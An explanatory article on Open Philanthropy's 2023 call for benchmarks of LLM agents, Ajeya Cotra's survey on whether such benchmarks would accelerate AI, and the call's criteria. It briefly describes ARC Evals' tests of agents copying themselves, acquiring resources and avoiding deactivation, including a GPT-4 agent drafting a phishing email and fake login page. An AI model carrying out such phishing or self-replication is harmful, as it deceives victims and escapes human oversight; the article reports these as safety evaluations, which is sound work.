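# Open Philanthropy's 2023 request for proposals on benchmarking LLM agents

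## The funder, the agents and the benchmarks of 2023

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, an American organisation that advises wealthy donors on their giving, published a request for proposals for new tests of AI agents. An agent here is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, connected to software that lets it take actions as well as answer questions. The call offered grants of $0.3 million to $3 million to measure how well agents do difficult work that people do for a living. Anyone could apply, whether they worked in a university, a nonprofit, a company or alone. Open Philanthropy hoped the results would reduce disagreement among experts about how capable and how dangerous AI would soon become. It conceded that building the tests might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, but judged the benefits larger. It had closed the call by late July 2024, after awarding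 $25 million in grants.

### Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

The organisation grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The joint project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became an independent organisation in June 2017. For most of its history it worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025).

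Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that it recommends grants and does not control the couple's money. Its budget nevertheless depended on their fortune. In 2022 the assets available for giving fell by roughly half, largely because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost value. By early 2024 the assets had regained about half of the loss, and annual giving had passed $750 million.

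Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, by which time it was regularly working with other donors. It said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It issued the request for proposals and made the first grants under its old name.

Open Philanthropy funds causes ranging from malaria vaccines to farm animal welfare, and AI is a small part of its portfolio. It chooses causes by their importance, their neglect by other funders, and their tractability, or the chance that money will achieve something. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky applied these criteria to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, which he defined as AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within twenty years. He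 expected its effects to be good on the whole, but thought they could be catastrophic if people misused the technology or if nobody could stop a highly capable system from pursuing a badly specified goal. Few researchers and almost no large donors were working on either problem, and he thought researchers could already do useful work on some technical questions.

Karnofsky also wrote that in this field it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good". His example was that loud warnings could lead to inaccurate press coverage and then to bad regulation. Seven years later, the worry about the call was instead that measuring AI would help people build it.

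By then Open Philanthropy had become more influential in the field. The FTX Future Fund, another large donor to work on catastrophic risks, had collapsed in late 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that paid for it. ChatGPT had made AI a political issue, and journalists had begun to ask whether Open Philanthropy had too much influence over the debate. Berger replied that the questions were fair, that he wanted more funders to join, and that his grantees disagreed "profoundly" with one another about the risks. He still saw little other philanthropic money in the area. Even if its grantees disagree, a dominant funder that pays for benchmarks has some influence over what the field measures.

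### How an agent works, and how a benchmark scores it

Open Philanthropy defined an LLM agent as a language model combined with a program that carries out the actions the model selects. The program operates tools such as a web browser or a terminal (a window for typing commands), returns the results to the model, and keeps a record of what has happened.

A code repository is a folder that holds a piece of software and the record of its changes. If a calendar application has a bug that files events on 31 December under the following year, a chatbot given a description of the bug can guess at the corrected code. A person must then find the right file in the repository, paste in the code and check whether it works.

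An agent starts from the same description and a list of permitted actions. The model produces a line of text, in this case a command to search the repository for code that formats dates. The program around the model runs the command on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from others, and adds the output, a list of files, to the model's input. The model's second command opens one of the files, its third changes a line, and its fourth runs the application's own tests. Two of them fail, the program adds the error messages to the input, and the model produces another edit. The loop ends when the model outputs a signal that it has finished, or when the program reaches a limit on steps or cost.

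The scaffold is everything in the agent apart from the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory of earlier steps and the limits. Its quality affects the result considerably. If the scaffold keeps only the last few outputs, the model may open the same file repeatedly. If it provides no way to run the tests, the model has to work without them. Two teams can therefore give the same model the same bug and get different results.

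A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. If the tasks are bugs to fix, an obvious rule is to run tests that the agent could not see and count the repairs that pass, so an agent that repairs 12 of 100 bugs scores 12%. To publish a first score, the benchmark's builders need to run an agent on it, called the baseline agent. Open Philanthropy required every applicant to report results from at least one baseline agent.

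The requirement had a drawback, because anyone who wants an accurate measurement has a reason to build a more capable agent. A score depends on both the model and its scaffold, so a poor baseline agent makes the model look less able than it is. Open Philanthropy turned away proposals whose main purpose was better agent design, but it accepted that some of the projects it funded might also improve agents.

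### Agents and their tests in autumn 2023

Agents were very new when the call came out, and Open Philanthropy described their impact so far as limited. Its examples included AutoGPT and BabyAGI, open-source programs in which a model splits a goal into steps and works through them; natbot, which controls a web browser; LangChain, a software library for connecting models to tools; and GPTs, OpenAI's customisable versions of ChatGPT. It pictured agents looking for a suitable house on a property website, or testing and debugging a short program.

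The best-known tests of language models did not involve agents. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and MATH, a set of competition problems, both measure how often a model correctly answers self-contained questions. Scores on such tests could also rise quickly. On MATH, the best result from a model without special training for the test rose from about 5% in 2021 to over 50% in mid-2022, a level that forecasters had expected in 2025.

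Several research groups had begun to build tests for agents, most of them set on the web. WebArena, by Zhou and colleagues, contains 812 tasks, including "Cancel order 3021" and a request for the cafés closest to a university library. In summer 2023, agents completed around 10% of them. Mind2Web, by Deng and colleagues, also tests whether agents can carry out everyday instructions on websites. AgentBench, by Liu and colleagues, tests an agent in a range of environments, some based on code, some on web pages and three on games.

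Open Philanthropy criticized each of these approaches for a different reason. Nobody knows how a score in a text adventure translates into effects on the economy, so optimists and sceptics can interpret the same score in opposite ways. The web tasks are realistic but small, so even if the next generation of agents completed all of them, observers still would not know how close those agents were to doing a professional's job. The second criticism is more damaging because it applies even to a well-made test. Low scores in 2023 showed that agents could not yet do easy tasks, but high scores later would show only that agents could do those tasks.

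Two other benchmarks came closer to what Open Philanthropy wanted. GAIA, by Mialon and colleagues, tests general assistants on questions that require tools such as web search. MLAgentBench, by Huang and colleagues, tests agents on research work. In most of its tasks, the agent has to improve the performance of a small AI model or other software, often with no clear limit on how much improvement is possible. Huang and colleagues also recorded the time and other resources the agent used, which gives a second measure of improvement. Open Philanthropy edited the call's web page after publication, so its list of examples may include work that appeared slightly after the call.

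The most ambitious tests came from ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The team later became a separate organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals tested whether an agent could acquire resources, copy itself to other computers and adapt to obstacles without human help, an ability they called autonomous replication and adaptation. Their tasks ranged from simple to very hard, and on the harder ones an agent took hundreds of actions. They graded each attempt as complete, partially complete or incomplete, and defined partial success for each task beforehand.

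In the phishing task, the agent had to trick a volunteer into giving up login details. An agent built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, researched the target online without help and wrote a reasonable email, but its copy of a Harvard login page did not look convincing. A three-level grade leaves out most of this detail, which would help an observer estimate how soon an agent could complete the whole task. Grading was also partly subjective, since somebody had to decide whether a fake page would fool the victim.

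Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, planned similar tests in its 2023 responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. The tasks were meant to take a competent human specialist roughly two to eight hours. Open Philanthropy used the ARC Evals and Anthropic tasks as the standard of difficulty for the hardest items in any benchmark it would fund.

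Ajeya Cotra, the Open Philanthropy researcher who drafted most of the call, is married to Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center. In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study*, Cotra (2023) ruled out ARC Evals as an applicant because of the marriage, though its methods influenced the call more than any other group's.

### The dispute behind the call

Open Philanthropy opened the call by describing a disagreement among experts. Some expected agents built from LLMs to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. Others thought that narrow tests and anecdotes had made the models seem far more capable than they were, and expected a modest effect on a few sectors before the technology ran into fundamental limits. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023), published the same day, gave the first group's timeline more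 loosely as "within decades".

In its notes to the call, Open Philanthropy cited both people who thought AI might soon surpass humans and people who were more skeptical. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers wrote in a paper that society must take seriously the possibility of AI surpassing people in many critical domains "within this decade or the next". OpenAI called it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, and Anthropic thought most or all knowledge work might become automatable before long. Among the skeptics, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, held that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, had put human-level AI 30 to 50 years away. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, thought it at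 least 80% likely that human-level AI would need something beyond deep learning, the method behind all current LLMs.

The two camps were answering slightly different questions. The statements on the first side are mostly about what is possible, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that none of them explicitly mentions LLM agents; it inferred the connection from conversations with researchers. LeCun, Ng and Marcus were talking about human-level intelligence, and a technology can fall well short of that and still transform many jobs. The call therefore presents a sharper dispute than its notes do. The two camps did disagree, though, and a forecasting exercise had quantified the disagreement.

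In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament in which subject experts and skilled forecasters debated the chances of catastrophe. The most worried third of participants gave a median probability of 7.5% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected nearly the same scores on existing benchmarks by 2030, about 87% on MATH and 89% on MMLU. Progress on those tests could therefore match both groups' forecasts without resolving their disagreement about extinction.

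In a follow-up project, the groups did disagree about whether ARC Evals, or a similar project, would conclude by 2030 that leading models could replicate autonomously, gather resources and avoid deactivation in the wild. The worried group put the probability at 28.3% and the sceptics at 1%. The sceptics also indicated that such a finding would make them more concerned. Open Philanthropy called this preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic tests can change minds. The caution is justified, since people are not always good at predicting what would persuade them. The evidence explains why the call favoured tasks with real consequences, one of the criteria it named the three Cs.

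### What a benchmark gives to developers

Some people worried that the call would cause acceleration, meaning faster progress towards powerful AI as a result of some piece of work, whatever its purpose. Cotra saw two ways in which better measurement could do this. A strong result might reveal a commercial use and attract investment, and a reliable score might let researchers try out changes to a model's design or training and keep those that help. The benchmark would then become a capability target, a test that developers work to score well on, which would steer and speed up their research. Realistic tasks and a scale fine enough to register small gains make a benchmark more informative, but they also make it more useful as a target. Keeping the tasks secret would make them harder to train on, but strong results could still attract investment, and outsiders would be less able to check them.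 Cotra weighed these risks against the value of convincing people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and of letting governments and companies tie precautions to measured abilities. She believed that the benefits were greater, but she did not want to rely on her own judgement alone, so she consulted 47 people who worked on existential risk from AI before publishing the call.

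## Summer 2023: the survey on whether the call would do harm

Cotra emailed the 47 people in late summer 2023 with the subject line "Survey on whether measuring AI capabilities is harmful" and asked them to reply by 8 September. She said she wanted to launch a call for better measurements of what systems built from LLMs can do in the real world, and that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer. She thought the benefits outweighed this harm and asked whether the recipients agreed. The email linked to a one-page discussion of the risks and benefits and a four-page description of the projects she hoped to fund.

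### Cotra's argument for going ahead

Cotra expected the work to accelerate AI progress, which she considered a serious downside because she thought the world was not ready for very powerful AI. She weighed two benefits against it.

The first benefit was persuasion. Many people who could prepare for powerful AI do not believe it is close, and tests on realistic work might convince them that it is, "if that's true", as Cotra put it. If powerful AI is far off, the same tests should show agents failing at hard tasks year after year, which would give the people who worried most a reason to worry less.

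The second was a system of precautions tied to measured abilities. A developer might promise, for instance, that once a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without help, the company will protect the model against theft to a stated standard before training a stronger one. The promise needs a test so that everyone knows when the model has reached that point. Without one, the company and its critics would have to settle the question when the company had the most to lose from the answer.

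*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* shares Cotra's view. It argues that publishing what AI agents can and cannot do significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI, even if it draws more investment into the field. Its argument extends to publishing tasks, scores and even details of agent design that slightly improve on existing agents, where these are hard to separate from the results. Publishing a benchmark with a good baseline agent reveals some of all three.

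Both of Cotra's benefits depend on people acting on the test results, but the harm doesn't, because a company can use a good benchmark to improve its models even if no government bases a rule on it. Someone who expects governments and companies to ignore worrying results should therefore judge the call much more harshly than Cotra did, even if they agree with her about how much it would speed up AI.

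### The unilateralist's curse

According to Cotra, the survey was meant to check whether launching the call would be a case of the "unilateralist's curse". Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this name to a problem that arises when several people or organisations can each take some action alone. All of them want the common good, but they disagree about whether the action would serve it. The one who thinks best of the action is the most likely to take it, and if the action is harmful, that one has made the largest mistake. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, each of twenty nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead.

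Suppose five funders each consider paying for a project that would do harm, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it good. If they judge independently, the chance that all five get it right is 0.8^5, or about 33%. One mistaken funder is enough to start the project, so it has a 67% chance of going ahead. With ten funders, the chance rises to 89%.

If the five funders vote and follow the majority, the project goes ahead only when at least three of them are mistaken. The chance of that is about 6% in total (5.1% for exactly three, 0.6% for exactly four and 0.03% for all five).

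Bostrom and colleagues give the formula P = 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of agents (here, people or organisations able to act) and p is the chance that any one of them wrongly judges a harmful project good. In their model, each agent's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error, so p is the chance that the error is larger than the harm. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, p is about 16%, and with four agents the chance that somebody acts is about one half. Among harmful projects, slightly harmful ones are the most likely to go ahead, because a small error is enough to make them look good. The result doesn't depend on greed or a general bias towards action.

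Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, that good projects get blocked. If a project is good and each of the five funders has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it bad, at least one of them vetoes it 67% of the time. Cotra's test was whether a majority of informed people would want to stop the call, so one objector could not block it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They can start by sharing their evidence, although people often still disagree afterwards. They can also require a higher estimate of the project's value before acting. In one version of the model, two agents should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four agents only if it is above 1. Or they can keep their opinions and let the group decide, for instance by majority vote. With five agents, a vote does nearly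 as well as knowing the project's true value.

Cotra's survey resembled a vote. She did not promise in her email to follow the result, but she wrote that if 80% of such people voted one way, anyone who wanted to reverse the conclusion would have to give the dissenters much more weight. The basic proposal gives a vote to everyone able to take the action, which for the call would have meant a handful of rich donors. Cotra instead chose voters for their knowledge of the subject. Bostrom and colleagues mention that possibility, along with a vote for everyone affected, and leave the choice open.

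The curse may not have applied strongly to the call. It grows with the number of organisations that could act, and Open Philanthropy had few rivals among donors in this field. If no one else could have issued the call, N is 1 and only the ordinary risk of being wrong remains. But researchers were already building tests for agents without Open Philanthropy's money, and each new group that publishes one adds to N.

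Some people doubt that the curse deserves so much attention. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum essay, argues that people who act alone already face punishment, social pressure and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things, and that another norm favouring conformity would slow progress almost everywhere. It makes some allowance for areas such as weapons technology, but holds that people there already understand the dangers. Bostrom and colleagues concede part of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War against the presumed judgement of most of his colleagues, and admit that their principle might not have improved history overall.

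In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong accepted the theory and asked where it matters in practice. He pointed out that society often has other ways to catch a mistake. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials would test for them. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he considered future AI, though not the AI of 2016, a case of all three. The call had one later check of the kind he described, since Open Philanthropy could still turn down a harmful proposal. But nobody could take back a benchmark after a grantee had published it.

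### The questions and the answers

Thirty of the 47 people (64%) replied. Cotra had looked for relatively senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years. She tried to include academics, employees of AI companies, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. She also asked respondents to suggest people or schools of thought she had missed, and nobody did.

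The main question was "Ignoring opportunity cost, would running this RFP [request for proposals] be positive or negative". Respondents therefore had to compare the call with doing nothing, rather than with other uses of the same money and staff time. Eleven answered "positive", 14 "lean positive", four "no idea", one "lean negative" and none "negative".

Cotra concluded that 29 of 30 respondents (97%) would not vote to stop the call, including four who were undecided. The other 25, or 83% of all respondents, favoured it, which is still above the 80% she had mentioned in her email.

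"Positive" meant that a respondent was as confident the call was good as they ever got about disputed questions of AI strategy. For example, Cotra told anyone who never goes much above 55% on such questions to choose "negative" if they thought it 55% likely that the call was bad. By the same rule, a "positive" answer could mean a 55% probability that it was good. The options also covered only how likely the call was to do good, not how large the harm might be. A respondent who thought the call was probably useful, but had a small chance of making a catastrophe much more likely, could say so only in a comment.

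Respondents could give their first instinct, before deep thought or deference to others. Sixteen liked the idea, 11 felt torn, and the other three either disliked it or had no strong instinct. At least nine people who did not start out in favour must therefore have ended up positive. Respondents also rated how far their views on sharing information about AI capabilities were their own, from 1 (almost entirely deferring to others) to 5. Of the 30, 25 gave themselves a 4 or a 5.

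Seventeen respondents let Cotra publish their names. They included Bostrom himself, the philosopher Toby Ord, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Eight of the 17 also released their answers:

| Respondent | First instinct | Independence (1 to 5) | Overall view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | torn | 4 | lean positive |
| Buck Shlegeris | in favour | 3 | lean positive |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | in favour | 5 | positive |
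| Evan Hubinger | in favour | 4 | lean positive |
| Jonathan Uesato | in favour | 5 | positive |
| Michael Aird | torn | 3 | lean positive |
| Nate Soares | torn | 5 | no idea |
| Oliver Habryka | torn | 5 | lean positive |

The one person who leaned negative is not among them, so that person's reasons remain unknown.

### The reasons four respondents gave

Kokotajlo, Uesato, Habryka and Soares also allowed Cotra to publish their comments. The most critical came from Soares, who led MIRI. He agreed that knowing what AI systems can do is close to necessary, and thought that measurement could help or hurt depending on how well people did it. But he saw a good chance that the tests would give people a false sense of security and fail to measure the real problems. Even if the tests measured the right things, he did not think anyone had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous abilities appeared.

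Soares expected one of two outcomes at that point. Developers might train their systems until the warning signs disappeared, or carry on into disaster. Or humanity might recognise the danger, slow down a great deal and reach advanced technology another way, perhaps by emulating human brains on computers. In either case, he would have preferred the effort to go immediately into hard limits on current methods and into alternatives to them. He could imagine tests helping to set and enforce such limits but did not expect people to use them that way.

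Soares disputes the benefits in Cotra's argument. If nobody will act on a warning, a better warning is worth little, and the acceleration remains. Cotra would have to reply that a clear measurement changes what governments and companies are willing to do. Neither could have shown in 2023 whether it does, which may be why Soares answered "no idea" instead of "negative".

The approval of Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss these risks, depended on what the money would fund. He worried that the call might pay for research that makes leading models better at acting on their own. For example, he thought a $5 million grant to train such models on a large variety of games would be bad. Projects to fine-tune existing models (give them some extra training) would, in his view, probably be good on balance if they cost less than about $1 million. He was more confident that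 slowing AI down is good and that people should talk openly about existential risk.

The call's limit of $3 million per grant ruled out his example as a single grant, but still allowed projects well above the $1 million he was comfortable with. The final rules did more to address his concern by excluding projects whose main purpose was better agent design.

Uesato, a machine learning researcher, was confident that the call would do good and even more confident about tests of dangerous abilities. Such tests are more clearly about safety, their results leave less room for interpretation, and they are less directly useful for advancing AI in general. A company has little commercial reason to raise its model's score on designing weapons, but it can sell a model that is better at office work. By this reasoning, the benchmarks economists would learn the most from, those of ordinary professional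 work, are also the most likely to speed up AI development.

Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, answered "positive" but said he was not confident, as was usual for him on AI strategy. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. The main question excluded such alternatives, but Open Philanthropy had to consider them because money it gave to benchmarks could not go to other work on AI risk.

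### How far the result can be trusted

The low response rate could not have hidden a majority against the call. Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 people surveyed would still have been in favour, with 18 against and four undecided.

The number of invitations is therefore not the problem, although the margin is thinner in this worst case. If four supporters changed sides, the opponents would lead by 22 to 21. Among the people who replied, 13 supporters would have had to change sides to put the opponents ahead.

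That calculation assumes that people answered candidly. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Cotra posted the results in November, thought that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. The commenter pointed out that Cotra had great influence over grants in the field, had apparently chosen the 47 people herself, and had sent them an email beginning "I want to launch". The commenter took no position on the call itself. The survey was also not anonymous.

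Open Philanthropy was aware of this kind of problem in other settings. Its advice to grantmakers, *Managing funder grantee dynamics responsibly*, recommends surveys of grantees that allow or require anonymity. It also warns that grantees sometimes change their plans to suit a funder's casual suggestion, even when they have good reasons to think it is a bad idea. Not everyone on Cotra's list depended on Open Philanthropy, but many people who work on existential risk from AI receive its grants or may one day apply for them. For them, it is riskier to tell its programme officer that her new project would do harm than to agree with her.

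It is hard to say how much this shifted the answers. Soares and Habryka criticised the idea under their own names, so disagreement was clearly possible. But they were probably among the people least likely to be intimidated, so their candour is weak evidence about anyone with a pending grant application. The wording could have pushed answers in either direction, since Cotra stated her own view before asking the question but also put the word "harmful" in the subject line.

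Some respondents were closer to the project than others. The 17 people named include Cotra's husband, Paul Christiano. She had barred ARC Evals, part of his organisation, from applying, but she did not exclude him from the survey. Luke Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, and Coefficient Giving now lists him as its managing director for AI governance and policy. Neither's answers are public. Removing both would leave at least 23 supporters among the other 28 respondents, so including them affects appearances more than the total.

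Shared opinions are a more serious problem. In the example of the five funders, a majority vote works because the funders make their mistakes independently. If thirty people each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging a harmful call good, the chance that 25 or more of them would do so is less than one in a trillion. Nobody should believe the survey was that reliable, because people who work on existential risk from AI read the same essays, meet at the same conferences and often trust the same few thinkers, so many of them are likely to make the same mistake. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* made the general point that a majority who all took their opinion from one guru should count for little more than the guru.

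Habryka said he had learned much of his thinking from people around MIRI, although he would not defer to them much on this question. Respondents rated their own independence highly, which is somewhat reassuring, but people are not good judges of where their opinions came from. Cotra tried to address this by including rival schools of thought. That made the sample better than a poll of her colleagues, but it included nobody from outside the field, such as an economist who studies technology or a sceptic who thought the concern misplaced. Sceptics would probably have worried less about acceleration, so leaving them out may have made the survey harder for the call to pass.

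Respondents also judged a document that differed from the final calls. Cotra had written the four-page description in late July and early August, when she planned a single request for proposals. The description covered agent benchmarks, randomised trials of how much LLMs help people at work, opinion polls, collections of case studies, forecasts and workshops. She divided the material into two calls only after the survey.

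Someone who liked the polls and trials but doubted the agent benchmarks could reasonably have answered "lean positive" to the whole package, and the published numbers don't separate opinions of the benchmarks from opinions of the rest. The benchmarks were the part most likely to speed up AI, since a survey of office workers gives a developer nothing to train on. The description also said the agent work would involve building agents as well as testing them, and it didn't give the size of the grants, on which Habryka's answer depended. On both points, the final call was more cautious or more specific than the draft people had approved.

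Open Philanthropy nonetheless used the survey to defend both final calls. In its slides presenting them, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, it acknowledges the worry that benchmarks would accelerate AI and responds that developers can sometimes keep their benchmarks private. The presenter adds a personal view that, for most benchmarks, agreement about capabilities and better governance outweigh the drawbacks. For more discussion, the slides cite Cotra's survey of 30 "AI safety researchers", a loose description, since the group included philosophers, policy specialists and a member of the funder's own staff.

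## November 2023: what the call asked for and why

On 10 November 2023, two months after the survey's deadline, Cotra announced both calls. The companion call invited broad studies of LLMs' effects, such as trials of how much they help people at work, while the benchmarking call funded only tests of agents. Open Philanthropy wanted tests on which strong scores would change sceptics' minds and weak scores would reassure worried experts for the time being.

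### The abilities Open Philanthropy wanted to foresee

Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that would help people predict three "extreme capabilities." Agents might replace or outperform humans in professions that employ a large share of the workforce. They might become able to steal or destroy billions of dollars in value, kill thousands of people, or develop and spread weapons such as engineered pathogens. Or they might hugely speed up research, especially AI research, by automating the steps that slow it down.

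The tests had to help people predict dangerous abilities before agents had them, which is harder than detecting those abilities. A test that only the first catastrophically dangerous agent can pass is useless as a warning. Observers need scores that rise before then, and a reason to believe that rising scores mean agents are getting closer to the ability they fear.

Almost no existing benchmark was built for this. Open Philanthropy quoted Shevlane and colleagues, who made the same complaint in a 2023 paper. In a 2022 survey they cited, 36% of AI researchers thought that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, yet very few tests addressed risks of that size.

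Question-and-answer tests don't measure a model's ability to act. A chatbot can advise a thief on stealing someone's identity, but a capable agent could carry out every step of the theft, and a quiz on identity theft measures only the quality of the advice. Games and web tasks do require the model to act, but Open Philanthropy thought their scores were too open to interpretation.

Open Philanthropy wanted experts to agree because the right policy depended on how capable agents would become. If agents would soon outperform people at everything, it thought that controlling them should perhaps be an international priority on par with limiting nuclear weapons, and that even a worldwide ban on developing leading models could be justified. If the abilities were mostly hype, such rules would be "a huge overreach". If the truth was in between, lawmakers would need to know which abilities were coming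 so that they could write suitable rules. Benchmarks would bring experts closer to agreement, and policymakers could then rely on a scientific consensus when setting safety and security requirements.

This plan works only for disagreements about what agents can do. Two people may agree that agents will soon run companies but disagree about whether the agents would act against their owners, and no score on an office task will settle that. Open Philanthropy deliberately excluded tests of an agent's values, and it wanted to know how well agents perform when they don't refuse a request.

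### Construct validity

Open Philanthropy called its main criteria the three Cs. It took the first, construct validity, from psychological testing, where it means how closely a measurement matches what it is supposed to measure. For example, a researcher might measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. Someone unhappy may give a high answer because it is socially expected, so a high score does not guarantee high well-being, and a low score could also mislead.

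Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks to measure how much impact LLM agents would have on the real world in the near future. An agent might score well on bookkeeping tasks but have little impact because firms do not trust it with their accounts. Another might score badly because its scaffold is poor, even though the same model is already doing useful work with a better one.

Open Philanthropy therefore favoured tasks that come up in a real profession, or in doing real harm, and wanted as few departures from the real setting as possible. It would consider proposals based on video games or board games but held them to a higher standard. In the slides for its 29 November webinar for applicants, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, it acknowledged that there is "a fine line between simulation and game". Applicants could still argue for using an artificial setting.

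The slides also gave a more modest definition of the criterion. A benchmark should measure the skill it claims to measure, and everyone should agree that a high score implies a real-world capability. This standard is easier to meet than one based on predicting impact, because a test's builder can check whether an agent repaired the software but not whether companies will buy the agent. The difference turned out to matter. Cotra later wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that agents had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected on tasks lasting a few hours, but that she had again overestimated how useful they would be to people other than programmers.

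### Consequential tasks

The hardest tasks in a benchmark had to be important. Ideally, researchers with very different views would agree that an agent able to do them would have a massive economic effect, or would pose massive risks if someone misused it or it pursued the wrong goals.

Open Philanthropy's most extreme example came from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. He had proposed a new version of the Turing test, which originally asked whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. In Suleyman's version, someone tells an AI system to make a million dollars. An agent that can do this alone, for example by starting an online business, is very likely to affect the economy, so a success would be hard to dismiss. But an attempt could take months and lose real money, an agent could succeed by luck or fraud, and the test can't distinguish between agents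 until one succeeds.

The call asked for benchmarks in which at least one task would take a typical expert, in a fairly common and well-paid profession, a few hours or more. Most of the other tasks could be shorter and simpler, and Open Philanthropy reserved the right to fund some benchmarks that fell short of this standard, depending on what people proposed. The webinar slides suggested hacking tasks ranging from a well-known attack on databases to finding unknown flaws, medical tasks ending in diagnoses that take several days, and mathematics tasks ending in new results worth publishing in a journal.

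Tasks that take a few hours still leave out much of what professionals do. A software engineer may spend months on one project, remember why the team made each decision and notice when the customer has changed their mind. An agent could do every four-hour piece of the project and still fail at the whole. Predicting the automation of a profession from a benchmark of short tasks requires assuming that agents which master tasks of a few hours will soon master longer ones, and a sceptic can accept the scores but reject that assumption. According to Cotra's comment, the tasks that the call ended up funding took experts between 15 minutes and a few hours.

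### A continuous scale

Scores on several benchmarks, such as MATH, had shot up. Jumps like these give observers little time to react, so Open Philanthropy wanted scores that would rise more steadily as models and scaffolds improved. It said it was unsure how to achieve this, and quoted researcher Samuel Bowman's observation that a model can consistently fail at a task that a similar model trained at five or ten times the scale does well.

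Some of these jumps come from the scoring. If an agent must get all 50 steps of a task right and succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the task 0.5% of the time, since 0.9^50 is about 0.005. At 95% per step it completes the task 8% of the time, and at 99% it does so 61% of the time, so a steady improvement in reliability looks like a sudden jump. If the agent instead earns credit for the share of steps it completes before its first mistake, the average scores are about 18%, 35% and 78%, and the improvement is already clear from the first two.

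Open Philanthropy proposed several ways to give partial credit. Experts could rate from 0 to 100 how close the agent came to completing the task. A person could help whenever the agent got stuck, and the score would depend on how much help it needed. Researchers could also start the agent from a half-finished state and see whether it could complete the rest.

Another approach was to grade the tasks by difficulty. A software benchmark might begin with changing one feature of a small program and end with reorganising the code of a large one. Its builders could make the easier tasks from pieces of the hardest, or choose tasks by how long they take a person. If the hardest task takes five hours, for example, the benchmark could also include tasks that take ten minutes and one hour. Finally, some tasks have a natural quantity to measure, as most in MLAgentBench do.

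Even a benchmark with a smooth scale can saturate quickly, meaning that top systems score too high for it to separate them. Cotra expected the benchmarks to saturate sometime in 2026, but about a year later she thought tests of this kind were on track to do so by early 2025.

### What applicants could give up

Open Philanthropy thought the three Cs were in tension with several properties that researchers usually want in a benchmark, and it told applicants they could sacrifice those properties.

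Benchmarks could be expensive, with a single task taking hours and costing hundreds or thousands of dollars to run. They also did not need an automatic, objective score, since some work can only be judged by people. The slides gave the example of call centres, where the comparison between an agent and a human worker depends on what customers prefer. Cotra had earlier considered ways to make such judgements less disputable, such as showing a client two pieces of work, one by a freelancer and one by an agent, without saying which was which.

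Results also did not have to be exactly repeatable. One of Open Philanthropy's examples was to prepare a nice meal for four people, one of them vegetarian, on a fixed budget and within two hours. The agent would have to order the ingredients online, hire an assistant cook through a website and tell the cook what to do, so the result would vary with the cook. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was keen to fund such messy tasks even if that meant somewhat less rigour.

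Finally, the call accepted benchmarks of only ten or twenty tasks, because consequential tasks are hard to write and expensive to run. But small benchmarks give imprecise scores. If an agent has an even chance on each of 20 independent tasks, its score will typically miss the true figure of 50% by about 11 percentage points. With 812 such tasks, the typical error is less than two points. On a 20-task benchmark, an apparent improvement from eight tasks solved to ten may be chance, which is a problem for a benchmark meant to show a trend.

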